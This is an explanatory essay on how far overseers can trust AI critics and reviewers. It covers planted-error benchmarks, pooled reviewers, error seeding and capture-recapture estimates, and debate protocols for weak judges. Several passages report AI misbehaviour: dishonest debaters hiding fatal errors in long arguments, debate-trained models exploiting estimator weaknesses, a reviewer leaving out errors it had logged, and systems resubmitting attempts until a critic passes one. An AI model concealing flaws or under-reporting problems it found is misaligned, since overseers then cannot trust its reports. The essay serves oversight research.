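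A recall figure therefore applies only to one configuration of model, prompt and tools, one kind of error, and one field. Suppose that one paper in five misrepresents a source, and that Skepthical and GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt both report no citation problems. Suppose also that neither ever objects to a sound citation, which makes their reports as informative as possible. For an astrophysics paper, the risk falls from 20% to 11.8% after Skepthical's report, but only to 17.0% after GPT-5.5's. For a machine-learning paper, it falls to 10.4% and 9.5% respectively. An astrophysics editor who trusted GPT-5.5 because of its record on machine-learning papers would think its report had halved the risk, when the risk had fallen by only three percentage points. All four figures assume equal numbers of subtle, clear and blatant errors, as in the benchmark. If real citation errors are mostly subtle,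 the remaining risk is higher.

### Reviews that nearly always object to something

These systems will rarely give an overseer an empty review. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and 99 on the unaltered machine-learning papers. Zubeldia and colleagues had models and mechanical checks assess the flags, and only 2.8% of the astrophysics flags and 4.0% of the machine-learning flags were clearly false. For most of the other systems, the share of clearly false flags was also below 10%.

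These percentages depend on which flags a system raises. On the unaltered machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the short prompt, of which 12 were false. With the detailed prompt it raised 69, of which nine were false, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. The share rose because the detailed prompt had mainly removed general objections. Across the leading systems, only about 3% of these were false, compared with 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

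The team also tried a 471-word prompt that names the four kinds of error but says little about how to look for them. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, more than with the detailed prompt and almost as many as Skepthical. But 17.1% of its flags on unaltered astrophysics papers were false, compared with 3.4% with the detailed prompt.

The verdicts on flags are less reliable than those on planted errors, because the judges had no answer key for the flags. Their votes on general objections had correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for planted errors. No human checked these verdicts. The 2.8% figure covers only clearly false flags, and the other 97.2% include ambiguous ones, so they can't all be counted as correct.

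Even so, many of the flags on unaltered papers are probably right, because published papers contain a lot of mistakes. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. The checker was told to report only objective mistakes, and it flagged at least one in all but 19 papers. The researchers examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as giving the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Some were serious, such as a false theorem, for which the researchers constructed a counterexample.

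Hardly any paper is free of mistakes, so if "sound" means mistake-free, nobody can measure how often a reviewer is silent on sound papers. SWR-Bench counts every objection to an unaltered copy as a false alarm. Zubeldia and colleagues instead assess each flag, but they don't count errors already in the paper that no system flagged.

An overseer therefore has to say which flaws a null critique is supposed to rule out. "No misrepresented source" and "no mistake that changes a result" are usable definitions, since many papers satisfy them and reviewers often report no such flaw. Bianchi and colleagues' checker labels a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change results or mislead a typical reader. It applied this label at least once in about 27% of the papers. For the other 73%, it returned a null critique in this narrower sense, although it nearly always flagged something.

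An overseer who filters flags by severity can also miss a mistake that the checker found but underrated. Of the 86 confirmed mistakes that the researchers considered substantive, the checker had labelled 24 as minor. In a separate test, it found 60.0% of 90 planted mistakes of all kinds. If it also finds 60% of substantive mistakes, an overseer who reads only the flags labelled substantive would learn of about 43% of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers drew the flags only from papers in which the checker had labelled at least one mistake substantive. This excluded papers in which it had labelled every serious mistake as minor.

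### What counts as finding an error

In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 found only 39.1% of planted errors, although the checker that found 60.0% was built on the same model. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of errors. Bianchi and colleagues planted some mistakes that take little expertise to notice, such as miscalculations and typos in formulas. Xi, Rao and colleagues instead had a model extract the main claims of papers from a machine-learning conference and plant a conceptual error that invalidates one of those claims. They then told the same model that the paper contained an error and discarded any errors it found.

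OpenAI selected the bugs for CriticGPT in the same way, but the selection here was much harsher. The filters kept 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and only 7% of GPT-5's. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers. All five models in the study had lower recall on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's. GPT-5 itself found 30.9% of its own errors and 44.0% of Gemini's.

The detection rate also depends on how the answers are scored. Xi and colleagues told each model to look for errors and return up to ten excerpts from the paper, starting with the most significant. The model gets credit if any excerpt matches a passage affected by the error. In the same set of outputs, GPT-5's first excerpt matched for 9.0% of the papers, at least one of its first three for 19.2%, and at least one of its first ten for 39.1%. An editor who reads only the top three should therefore use the 19.2% figure. Even that may be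 too high, because the model doesn't have to explain what is wrong, so an excerpt it picked for a bad reason still counts. Zubeldia and colleagues credit a review only if it identifies the error.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and made 391 edits that break the link between results and claims. One edit changed the claim that a method beat certain earlier systems to the claim that it "outperforms all existing models". Another lowered a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807, so that it no longer supported the conclusions. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless edits, such as switching to British spelling or moving tables to the end.

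Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the edited and original papers, measuring whether reviews of the edited papers discussed soundness more, made fewer positive statements or gave a lower rating. They did not check whether a review named the broken step. None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits. The method can detect such a reaction, because it did so for a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the error and lowered its rating.

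Recall could still have been above zero, because a reviewer that names the broken step but drops another criticism of the paper's soundness could leave all three measures unchanged. The models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, are also old. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from the same collection and counted an error as found if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. By that standard, a review system with a small model trained for the task found 27% of the errors, and three systems using a much larger general model found 15% to 21%. Some of the remaining errors appear in the trained system's working notes but not in its review.

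The figure an overseer needs depends on what they read. A programme chair who sorts a thousand submissions by automatic rating sees only the rating, so they need Dycke and Gurevych's measure. If the rating doesn't fall when the logic breaks, a high rating is no evidence that the logic holds. An editor who reads every listed weakness can use recall based on mentions.

Dycke and Gurevych also found that harmless edits changed the content of the reviews considerably. When a reviewer assessed an original paper and a reworded copy, on average only 27% to 57% of all the assertions in the two reviews appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. Whether a review mentions a particular flaw therefore depends partly on chance, and an editor who has the same reviewer read two wordings of a paper may learn of a flaw that one review omits.

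## Estimating the errors that every reviewer missed

An editor who doubts a single AI reviewer can run several and read all their reports. Litvak tested how much this helps on ten open-access psychology papers. He planted ten errors in each, chosen from 62 kinds, ranging from statistical mistakes to faulty causal claims. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. For example, he deleted the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers calculated their main outcome measure.

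GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71 of the 100 errors, more than any other single system. The general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together caught 91, and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. Pooling their findings cut the miss rate from 29% to 7%. With only 100 errors, the true pooled miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

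### What different reviewers add

Litvak's leaderboard lists eleven systems. If each missed errors independently of the others, all eleven would miss about one error in 6,500. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they ran six models in the same open-source review system on 24 papers from eight fields. Individually, the models found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. Together they found 83.3%, but they would have found 99.3% if their misses had been independent.

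| Study | Missed by the best single reviewer | Missed by all, if misses were independent | Missed by all, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, eleven systems | 29% | 0.02% | 7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models | 28.4% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

The models find different errors. In the second study, the pool gained 11.7 percentage points over GPT-5.5 alone, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 15.1. But an editor who multiplied the six miss rates together would underestimate the pool's chance of missing an error by a factor of 24.

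In Litvak's test, running the general-purpose models three times on each paper found no more errors than running them once, although he notes that he could have varied the setting that controls how random their output is. Mahmud did raise that setting when he had three models judge each hardware design five times, and 93% to 94% of the designs still got the same verdict every time. Repeated passes by one critic also added little for mathematical proofs. An editor who wants three reviews should therefore use three different models.

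A human reviewer may add more than a fourth model would. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models and experts to name the limitations of studies on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts generally named different ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with human reviews of 70 conference papers and found about 7 paragraphs per paper that both criticised, 15 that only the AI systems criticised, and 9 concerns that only people raised. But much of what people added was about novelty and the paper as a whole, so a human reviewer might not catch many of the technical errors that a pool of models misses.

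### Omissions and false alarms

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data) and about having reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

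Reviewers can often catch a wrong number because it contradicts another number in the paper, but to notice a missing disclosure they have to know that it should be there. Litvak points to *AbsenceBench*, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about these omissions even if some are arguably not errors. Many sound studies, for example, were never preregistered. An editor could probably close part of the gap with a checklist of required disclosures, because the reviewer would then only have to look for each item.

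Litvak did not measure false alarms, so his results don't show how much an editor should trust a pool that finds nothing. The eleven systems wrote 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and he did not check how many were correct. A pool that writes this many comments can find nothing only when the question is limited to a particular kind of flaw, and only if none of its systems reports one. Adding systems therefore makes that result rarer for sound papers as well as flawed ones.

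Suppose GPT-5.5 misses 29% of statistical errors and the pool of eleven reviews misses 7%. Suppose also that GPT-5.5 reports no statistical error in 40% of the papers that have none. If the pool reports no statistical error in fewer than about 10% of those same papers, then the pool finding none is weaker evidence that a paper is free of statistical errors than GPT-5.5 alone finding none.

### Error seeding

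Litvak knew that seven errors had escaped because he had planted them. For natural errors nobody knows the total, but Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a way to estimate it for software in the early 1970s. A tester adds known errors to a program, a step called *seeding*, and then tests the program as usual. If the tester finds *v* of the *S* seeded errors, and natural errors are equally easy to find, then the *n* natural errors found are also about *v*/*S* of the total. The estimated total is

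$$\hat N=\frac{n}{v/S}=\frac{nS}{v}$$

If the tester finds 15 of 20 seeded errors and 30 natural ones, the program had about 40 natural errors, so about ten are still in it.

The same calculation gives a rough count of the mistakes in published AI papers. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 papers, and their checker's recall on planted mistakes was 60%. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes, or 7.3 per paper, of which the checker missed about 175. The researchers don't make this estimate, and say only that their counts are probably conservative.

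The checker caught 54 of the 90 mistakes, which gives a 95% interval for its recall of about 50% to 70%. The total number of mistakes is then roughly 380 to 530, which leaves about two to four and a half unreported in each paper.

Even this range is probably too narrow. The 90 planted mistakes went into 15 copies of five papers, each with at least one of the researchers as an author. Nguyen and colleagues point out that errors in one paper share its style and subject, so a reviewer that catches one is more likely to catch the others. If so, 90 mistakes in five papers provide less information than 90 spread across 90 papers. Zubeldia and colleagues found hardly any such link in their astrophysics papers, so the size of the problem is unclear.

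The 60 papers are also atypical because the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake in each. Across all 2,500 papers, the checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of those flags are correct, as in the 60 papers, and recall is 60%, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes.

The estimate depends most on whether the checker finds natural mistakes as easily as planted ones. The natural mistakes had already got past authors and peer reviewers, while some of the planted ones were easy to spot. If the checker finds only 40% of natural mistakes, the 60 papers contain about 660 of them, or 11 per paper.

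### Are planted errors as easy to find as natural ones?

Knight and Ammann (1985) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job and made 408 copies, each with one seeded error. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran, on average, before it failed.

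According to a later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, the experiment tested three assumptions. The results supported the assumption that seeded and natural errors are about equally hard to locate, since both could be arbitrarily hard. They contradicted the assumption that all errors of one type are equally hard to locate. They also contradicted the assumption that errors don't interfere with each other, because a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one.

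The support for equal difficulty is weaker than it seems, because two sets of errors can both include very hard ones and still differ in average difficulty, and Mills's estimate depends on the averages. If the averages match, unequal difficulty within a type distorts the estimate less, but a tester needs many seeded errors to get a stable figure. AI reviewers also often read code without running it, which changes which bugs are hard to find. A bug that crashes a program at once may be hard to spot by reading, and one that is obvious to a reader may be in a branch that almost never runs.

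*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. A mutant is a copy of a program in which a tool has made one small change, such as replacing an operator or deleting a statement. For each real fault, the researchers checked whether the test that developers had written to expose it also detected mutants that the existing tests had missed. It did for 73% of the faults.

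For the other 27%, it detected no new mutants. The researchers thought that better rules for making mutants could cover some of these faults, but 63, or 17% of all the faults, had no suitable counterpart. Most of the 63 were wrong algorithms. In another, the program checked whether *u* × *v* was zero when it should have checked whether *u* or *v* was. The two checks are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer can round the product of two tiny numbers down to zero.

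Test suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real faults. This is a good reason to use planted errors to decide which of two critics is better. Mills's formula requires more than this correlation, because it assumes that a critic detects planted and real errors at the same rate. Just and colleagues say that they do not interpret the absolute share of mutants that a test suite detects, which is the figure the formula uses.

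Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared how often tests detected mutants, hand-seeded faults and real faults. The tests detected mutants about as often as real faults, but hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. All the real faults came from one program of under 6,000 lines, and a replication with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

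For AI reviewers, the most direct evidence is Mahmud's comparison of real and synthetic bugs in the same hardware designs, where the synthetic ones were easier to catch. Because he knew the number of real bugs, his data can check Mills's formula. The models found 476 of the 504 real bugs and 98.2% of the synthetic ones, so the formula estimates about 485 real bugs in total. That implies nine were missed, but the models missed 28. Mahmud suggests the synthetic bugs were easier because each changes a single visible token, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right.

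Errors that a language model plants may cause a similar bias. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, one model wrote the errors and another filtered them. The researchers warn that both models may favour errors that language models detect easily, in which case the true recall of the researchers' six-model pool on natural errors is below 83.3%.

### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

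Overseers with two reviewers can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Overseers can apply this method, called *capture–recapture*, by treating each reviewer's list of errors as a catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a paper and reviewer B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15 errors, so A's recall appears to be two thirds, and A's 20 errors imply a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different errors, so five remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which traces the use of this method in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, gives a version by Chapman that behaves better with small numbers:

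$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of errors on both. In the example, the formula gives 29.5.

The calculation assumes that B's errors are a fair sample of all the errors, including those A missed. If both reviewers find the same errors easy, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose a paper has 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each reviewer independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each finds 50 errors, and 41 are on both lists. The simple estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61 errors. Since the two lists contain 59 different errors, the editor would conclude that about two remain, but the actual number is 41.

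Language models that name the same limitations are likely to produce this kind of overlap. Mills's method works better here, because hard errors don't skew its estimate as long as they make up the same proportion of the planted errors as of the real ones.

Other conditions push the estimate up. If an editor asks one reviewer to check the statistics and another to check the citations, their lists of errors will hardly overlap, even if together they find every error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* describes such a case, in which one method extracted citations by label and the other by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author needs to use only one of the two.

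False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers seldom invent the same flaw. If A and B each add ten false alarms to their lists and none match, the estimate in the first example rises from 30 errors to 30 × 25 / 10, or 75. Someone therefore has to check the reported errors before applying the formula.

With more reviewers, statisticians can relax some of the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four families of model, which differ in whether they assume that all bugs are equally easy to find and that all testers are equally good at finding them. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. Four AI reviewers are cheap to run, but if they share a blind spot, no version of the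 method will reveal it, because an error that none of them can find doesn't affect the overlap counts. If the errors in Litvak's papers had occurred naturally, capture–recapture with many systems could easily have estimated a total of about 93.

### When a critic catches every planted error

If a critic catches all the planted errors, Mills's formula implies that it has also found all the natural ones. A small test can't support that conclusion. A critic with miss rate *m* catches all of *n* independent planted errors with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

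$$m_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A critic that catches all 20 errors in a test could still have a miss rate of 14%. To show a miss rate below 1%, it has to catch about 300 errors without a miss.

In Mahmud's benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 114 buggy hardware designs and accepted 86.8% of the correct ones. Its miss rate on such bugs could still be as high as 2.6%, which would make its negative likelihood ratio 0.03. If 20% of designs were buggy before the review, up to 0.7% of the designs it accepted would be buggy.

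That is strong evidence of soundness, but less secure than the 95% suggests, because Gemini was one of 12 models in the study. If all 12 had a miss rate of 2.6% and missed bugs independently, there would be a 46% chance that at least one got a perfect score. An overseer who picks the critic with the perfect score should test it again on new errors.

The bound also assumes that each planted error is an independent test. Suppose a critic catches all 100 planted errors, ten in each of ten papers. If it tends to catch either all the errors in a paper or none, the test has only ten independent results, and the miss rate could be as high as 26% instead of 3%.

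Mills's model also covers a critic that catches every planted error in a work and reports no natural ones. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the confidence that no natural errors remain as *S*/(*S* + 1), where *S* is the number of planted errors, so 19 planted errors give 95%. If the work had one natural error, the critic would have found 19 of 20 errors and missed that one. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the hardest to find, so this happens at most one time in 20.

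Like Mayo's severity, this 95% describes the test, not the probability that the work is sound, which also depends on the base rate. It holds only if the natural error is no harder to find than the planted ones. If the natural error is a missing disclosure and the 19 planted errors are wrong numbers, the perfect score is almost no evidence that the critic would have found the missing disclosure.

### Weighting kinds of error by how often reviewers miss them

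A critic's average recall on planted errors can mislead if real papers contain a different mix of errors. Litvak planted errors evenly across his categories, and he points out that the kinds AI systems miss may be the most common or the most important in real papers. He considers correcting for this by running the best reviewer, or all of them, on real papers, sorting the reported errors by kind, and dividing the count for each kind by the recall on planted errors of that kind. If reviewers catch 10% of some kind, each one they report represents ten actual errors. This applies Mills's formula separately to each kind of error.

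The correction makes little difference in the data from Bianchi and colleagues. Their checker found 66.7% of planted mistakes in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in text and 53.8% in cross-references. More than half of the mistakes it flagged in published papers were mathematical, the kind it finds most reliably. Because the four recall rates are similar, weighting each kind by its own recall gives about 6.3 mistakes per paper across the 2,500 papers, close to the 6.5 from the overall recall.

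The correction matters more when recall varies widely, but it is also less reliable then. Suppose reviewers catch one of ten planted errors of some kind. The 95% interval for their recall runs from 0.3% to 45%, so each error of that kind they report in a real paper could represent from two to 400 actual errors. Any false alarm is multiplied by the same factor. Litvak's benchmark couldn't supply usable weights, since its 100 errors are spread over 62 kinds, an average of fewer than two per kind.

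As Litvak says, the method fails for kinds of error that no system can catch. The reviewers report none in real papers and have zero recall on planted ones, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. Their output would be the same whether real papers had no such errors or thousands. Litvak would ideally take the weights from a random sample of papers in which experts had identified the errors. That would cover kinds of error that people notice and AI systems don't, but the estimate's accuracy would then depend on how many errors the experts missed.

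## Flaws that a critic cannot locate or does not report

Recall counts every unreported flaw as a miss, but a critic can sometimes tell that a work is wrong without being able to find the error, and sometimes it finds the error but leaves it out of the critique. Researchers encountered the problem of errors that nobody can find while studying *debate*, a method in which one AI model argues for an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. If the attacker can't refute the argument, the judge takes that as a sign that the answer is correct.

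*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a pull request too complex for the judge to review. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The pull request's author traces the function step by step, and the attacker disputes a single step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the production system runs.

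Irving and two co-authors proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it could let a limited judge settle problems far harder than the judge could solve alone. Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Such a debater would find any flaw that exists, so if it reported none, the judge could conclude that there were none. Real debaters can miss flaws because their computing power is limited, which makes their silence weaker evidence.

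### Errors that both debaters know about but cannot find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves.

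The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, they made debaters state explicit claims, because dishonest debaters had been evasive. But a dishonest debater could still often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that some step was wrong because the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one.

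Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The honest debater argues that it has smaller prime factors, using a test that recognises numbers with smaller prime factors without finding those factors, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater argues that it has no smaller prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

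They don't think this particular example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If no mistake was identified, the judge could then count that in favour of the proof, but not in favour of the claims about X. The judge in the physics debates had no such clue. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 steps written out when less than half the argument was complete, and an error in any one of many steps could have undermined them.

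Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any step is wrong. The honest version has no wrong steps, and the dishonest version has one. A judge who checks 20 random steps finds no error in the honest version and misses the error in the dishonest version 98% of the time. The negative likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98, and finding nothing lowers a 50% chance of a flaw only to 49.5%. If an attacker can do no better than search at random, its failure to find a flaw after 20 steps is equally weak evidence.

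If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails only when at least 100 of them are wrong, checking 20 steps at random will find an error in a failing argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or that fail only when they have many flaws. But they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so their experiments don't show how often a better critic would have found them.

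### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different form of debate for such cases. One model, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find an error. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and says which. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge can check the disputed point. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

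Suppose a false argument has 100 subclaims, one of which is wrong, and neither model can identify it. In the original debate, the attacker loses because it can't point to the error. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 99%, and the prover can't show that any of these probabilities is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

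But the estimator can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims and each is 99% likely, the chance that the conclusion holds can be anywhere from 99%, if the errors would all occur together, to zero, if exactly one error is certain to occur. If the conclusion needs only any 60 of the 100, it is at least 97% likely, however the errors are related.

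An honest prover can therefore count on winning only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds if the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. For a pull request, the prover could supply enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. The method rejects sound work when the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. The guarantee against false arguments holds without the stability assumption.

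An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this. The method has not yet been shown to work in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play rather than learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But both models started from a version of Llama with only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how current large models would do.

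### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The evidence for simpler forms of debate is better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In one condition, the solver defended its answer unopposed. In the other, a critic based on the same strong model also examined the answer and chose whether to agree with it.

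The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weak judge. In those three, the judge accepted incorrect answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit over a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, which used less capable models, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more or whether general ability explains both.

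*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post about the study, gives an example of each outcome. One task asks for a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the program checked only that *s* was at least *n*. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With the critic, the judge worked through a case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program fails when *n* = 0, but the judge dismissed the objection, citing a special case for zero that was not in the code.

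The second judge was gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. It had done its own checking for 82% of its correct verdicts on programming problems when the solver argued alone, but for only 31% when a critic took part. A critic can therefore make a weak judge check less, which is dangerous if the critic endorses a flawed answer.

In a later version of the post, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported that debate helped in five of eight pairings. They also measured how much judges depended on the critic. On programming problems, the judge's recall in the stronger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without scrutiny. The problems that the critic got wrong were probably harder for the judge too, which may explain some of the drop.

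Debate's advantage in these comparisons comes partly from the weakness of the alternative, in which the solver defends its answer unopposed. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B as judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with the unopposed defence, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so the critic offset the effect of the solver's one-sided defence but gave the judge no further benefit.

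### Critics that notice more than they report

In their 2022 planted-flaw study of summaries, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues also asked a model whether an answer had any flaw and, separately, asked it to describe one. A critique requires both abilities. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. A model could recognise that this summary had a flaw and still fail to name the omission.

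OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that the models it tested were better at recognising flawed answers than at producing a valid criticism, and that larger models did not clearly close the gap. It concludes that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". Those models are very old, but GPT-5.5 had a similar gap in Kong and colleagues' study of proofs, where it sometimes rejected an invalid proof without finding the errors that experts had identified.

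An overseer who asks only for specific flaws loses the information in the critic's overall verdict. Suppose a critic examines 1,000 works, 200 of which are flawed. For each one, the critic names a flaw, judges the work flawed without being able to explain why, or finds nothing wrong.

| Critic's response | Flawed works | Sound works | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a flaw | 120 | 80 | 60% |
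| Judges the work flawed but can't explain why | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Finds nothing wrong | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |

If the critic can report only flaws that it can name, the overseer cannot tell the last two groups apart, and 10% of the works in them are flawed. If the overseer also asks for the critic's verdict, it can separate 120 works with a one-in-three chance of a flaw from 680 with a chance of about one in 17.

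Critics also leave out errors described in their own notes. While reading a paper, the review system *ProReviewer* keeps a log in which it marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. It then writes a review based on the log. Its developers, Fang, Feng and Gurevych, examined 50 cases in which the review did not mention an error planted in a paper's conclusions. In 44% of them, ProReviewer had recorded the inconsistency in its log. In one case, it marked a claim as weak in the log because the conclusion overstated the results, but in the review it criticised only missing comparisons and limited experiments.

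The reviews mentioned 27% of the planted errors in conclusions. If the log contains 44% of the other 73%, the system found about 59% of all the planted errors, more than twice as many as it reported. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 50% to 69%.

The system's training may explain some of the omissions. It rewarded reviews for technical depth, references to specific parts of the paper, and an overall score close to that of human reviewers. A review also had to list at least one weakness, but the reward did not require it to report every problem in the log.

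Reading the log would not help much with other kinds of error. In about half of the cases where the system missed a planted change to a number in the results, it had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure. Log entries can also be wrong. In an audit of entries cited in reviews, 12.8% misrepresented the paper, for example by taking a number from the wrong row of a table. An overseer who reads the whole log will therefore learn of more real errors but also have to check more false reports.

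### Retrying until the critic is silent

An AI system can produce many attempts at a hard problem and submit the first one in which the critic finds no flaw. Suppose 1% of its attempts are sound, and the critic passes 80% of sound attempts and 10% of flawed ones. Of 1,000 attempts, the critic passes 8 of the 10 sound ones and 99 of the 990 flawed ones, so 92.5% of the attempts it passes are flawed.

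Making more attempts doesn't change this percentage. It only makes it more likely that the critic will accept something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with sound work after at most *n* attempts as

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

where *a* is the chance that an attempt is both sound and accepted, here 0.008, and *s* is the chance that an attempt is accepted at all, here 0.107. As *n* grows, the result approaches *a*/*s*, or 7.5%.

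| Maximum number of attempts | No attempt accepted | Sound attempt accepted | Flawed attempt accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 32.2% | 5.1% | 62.7% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 7.5% | 92.2% |

The low base rate causes this result. If half of the attempts were sound, only 11% of those the same critic accepted would be flawed. To match that figure when only 1% of attempts are sound, the critic could pass no more than about one flawed attempt in 1,000.

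Base rates this low do occur. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After human experts evaluated the results, the project counted 13 of the 700, or 1.9%, as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Newer models would probably solve more, but anyone who uses a model on problems at the limit of its ability will see mostly flawed attempts.

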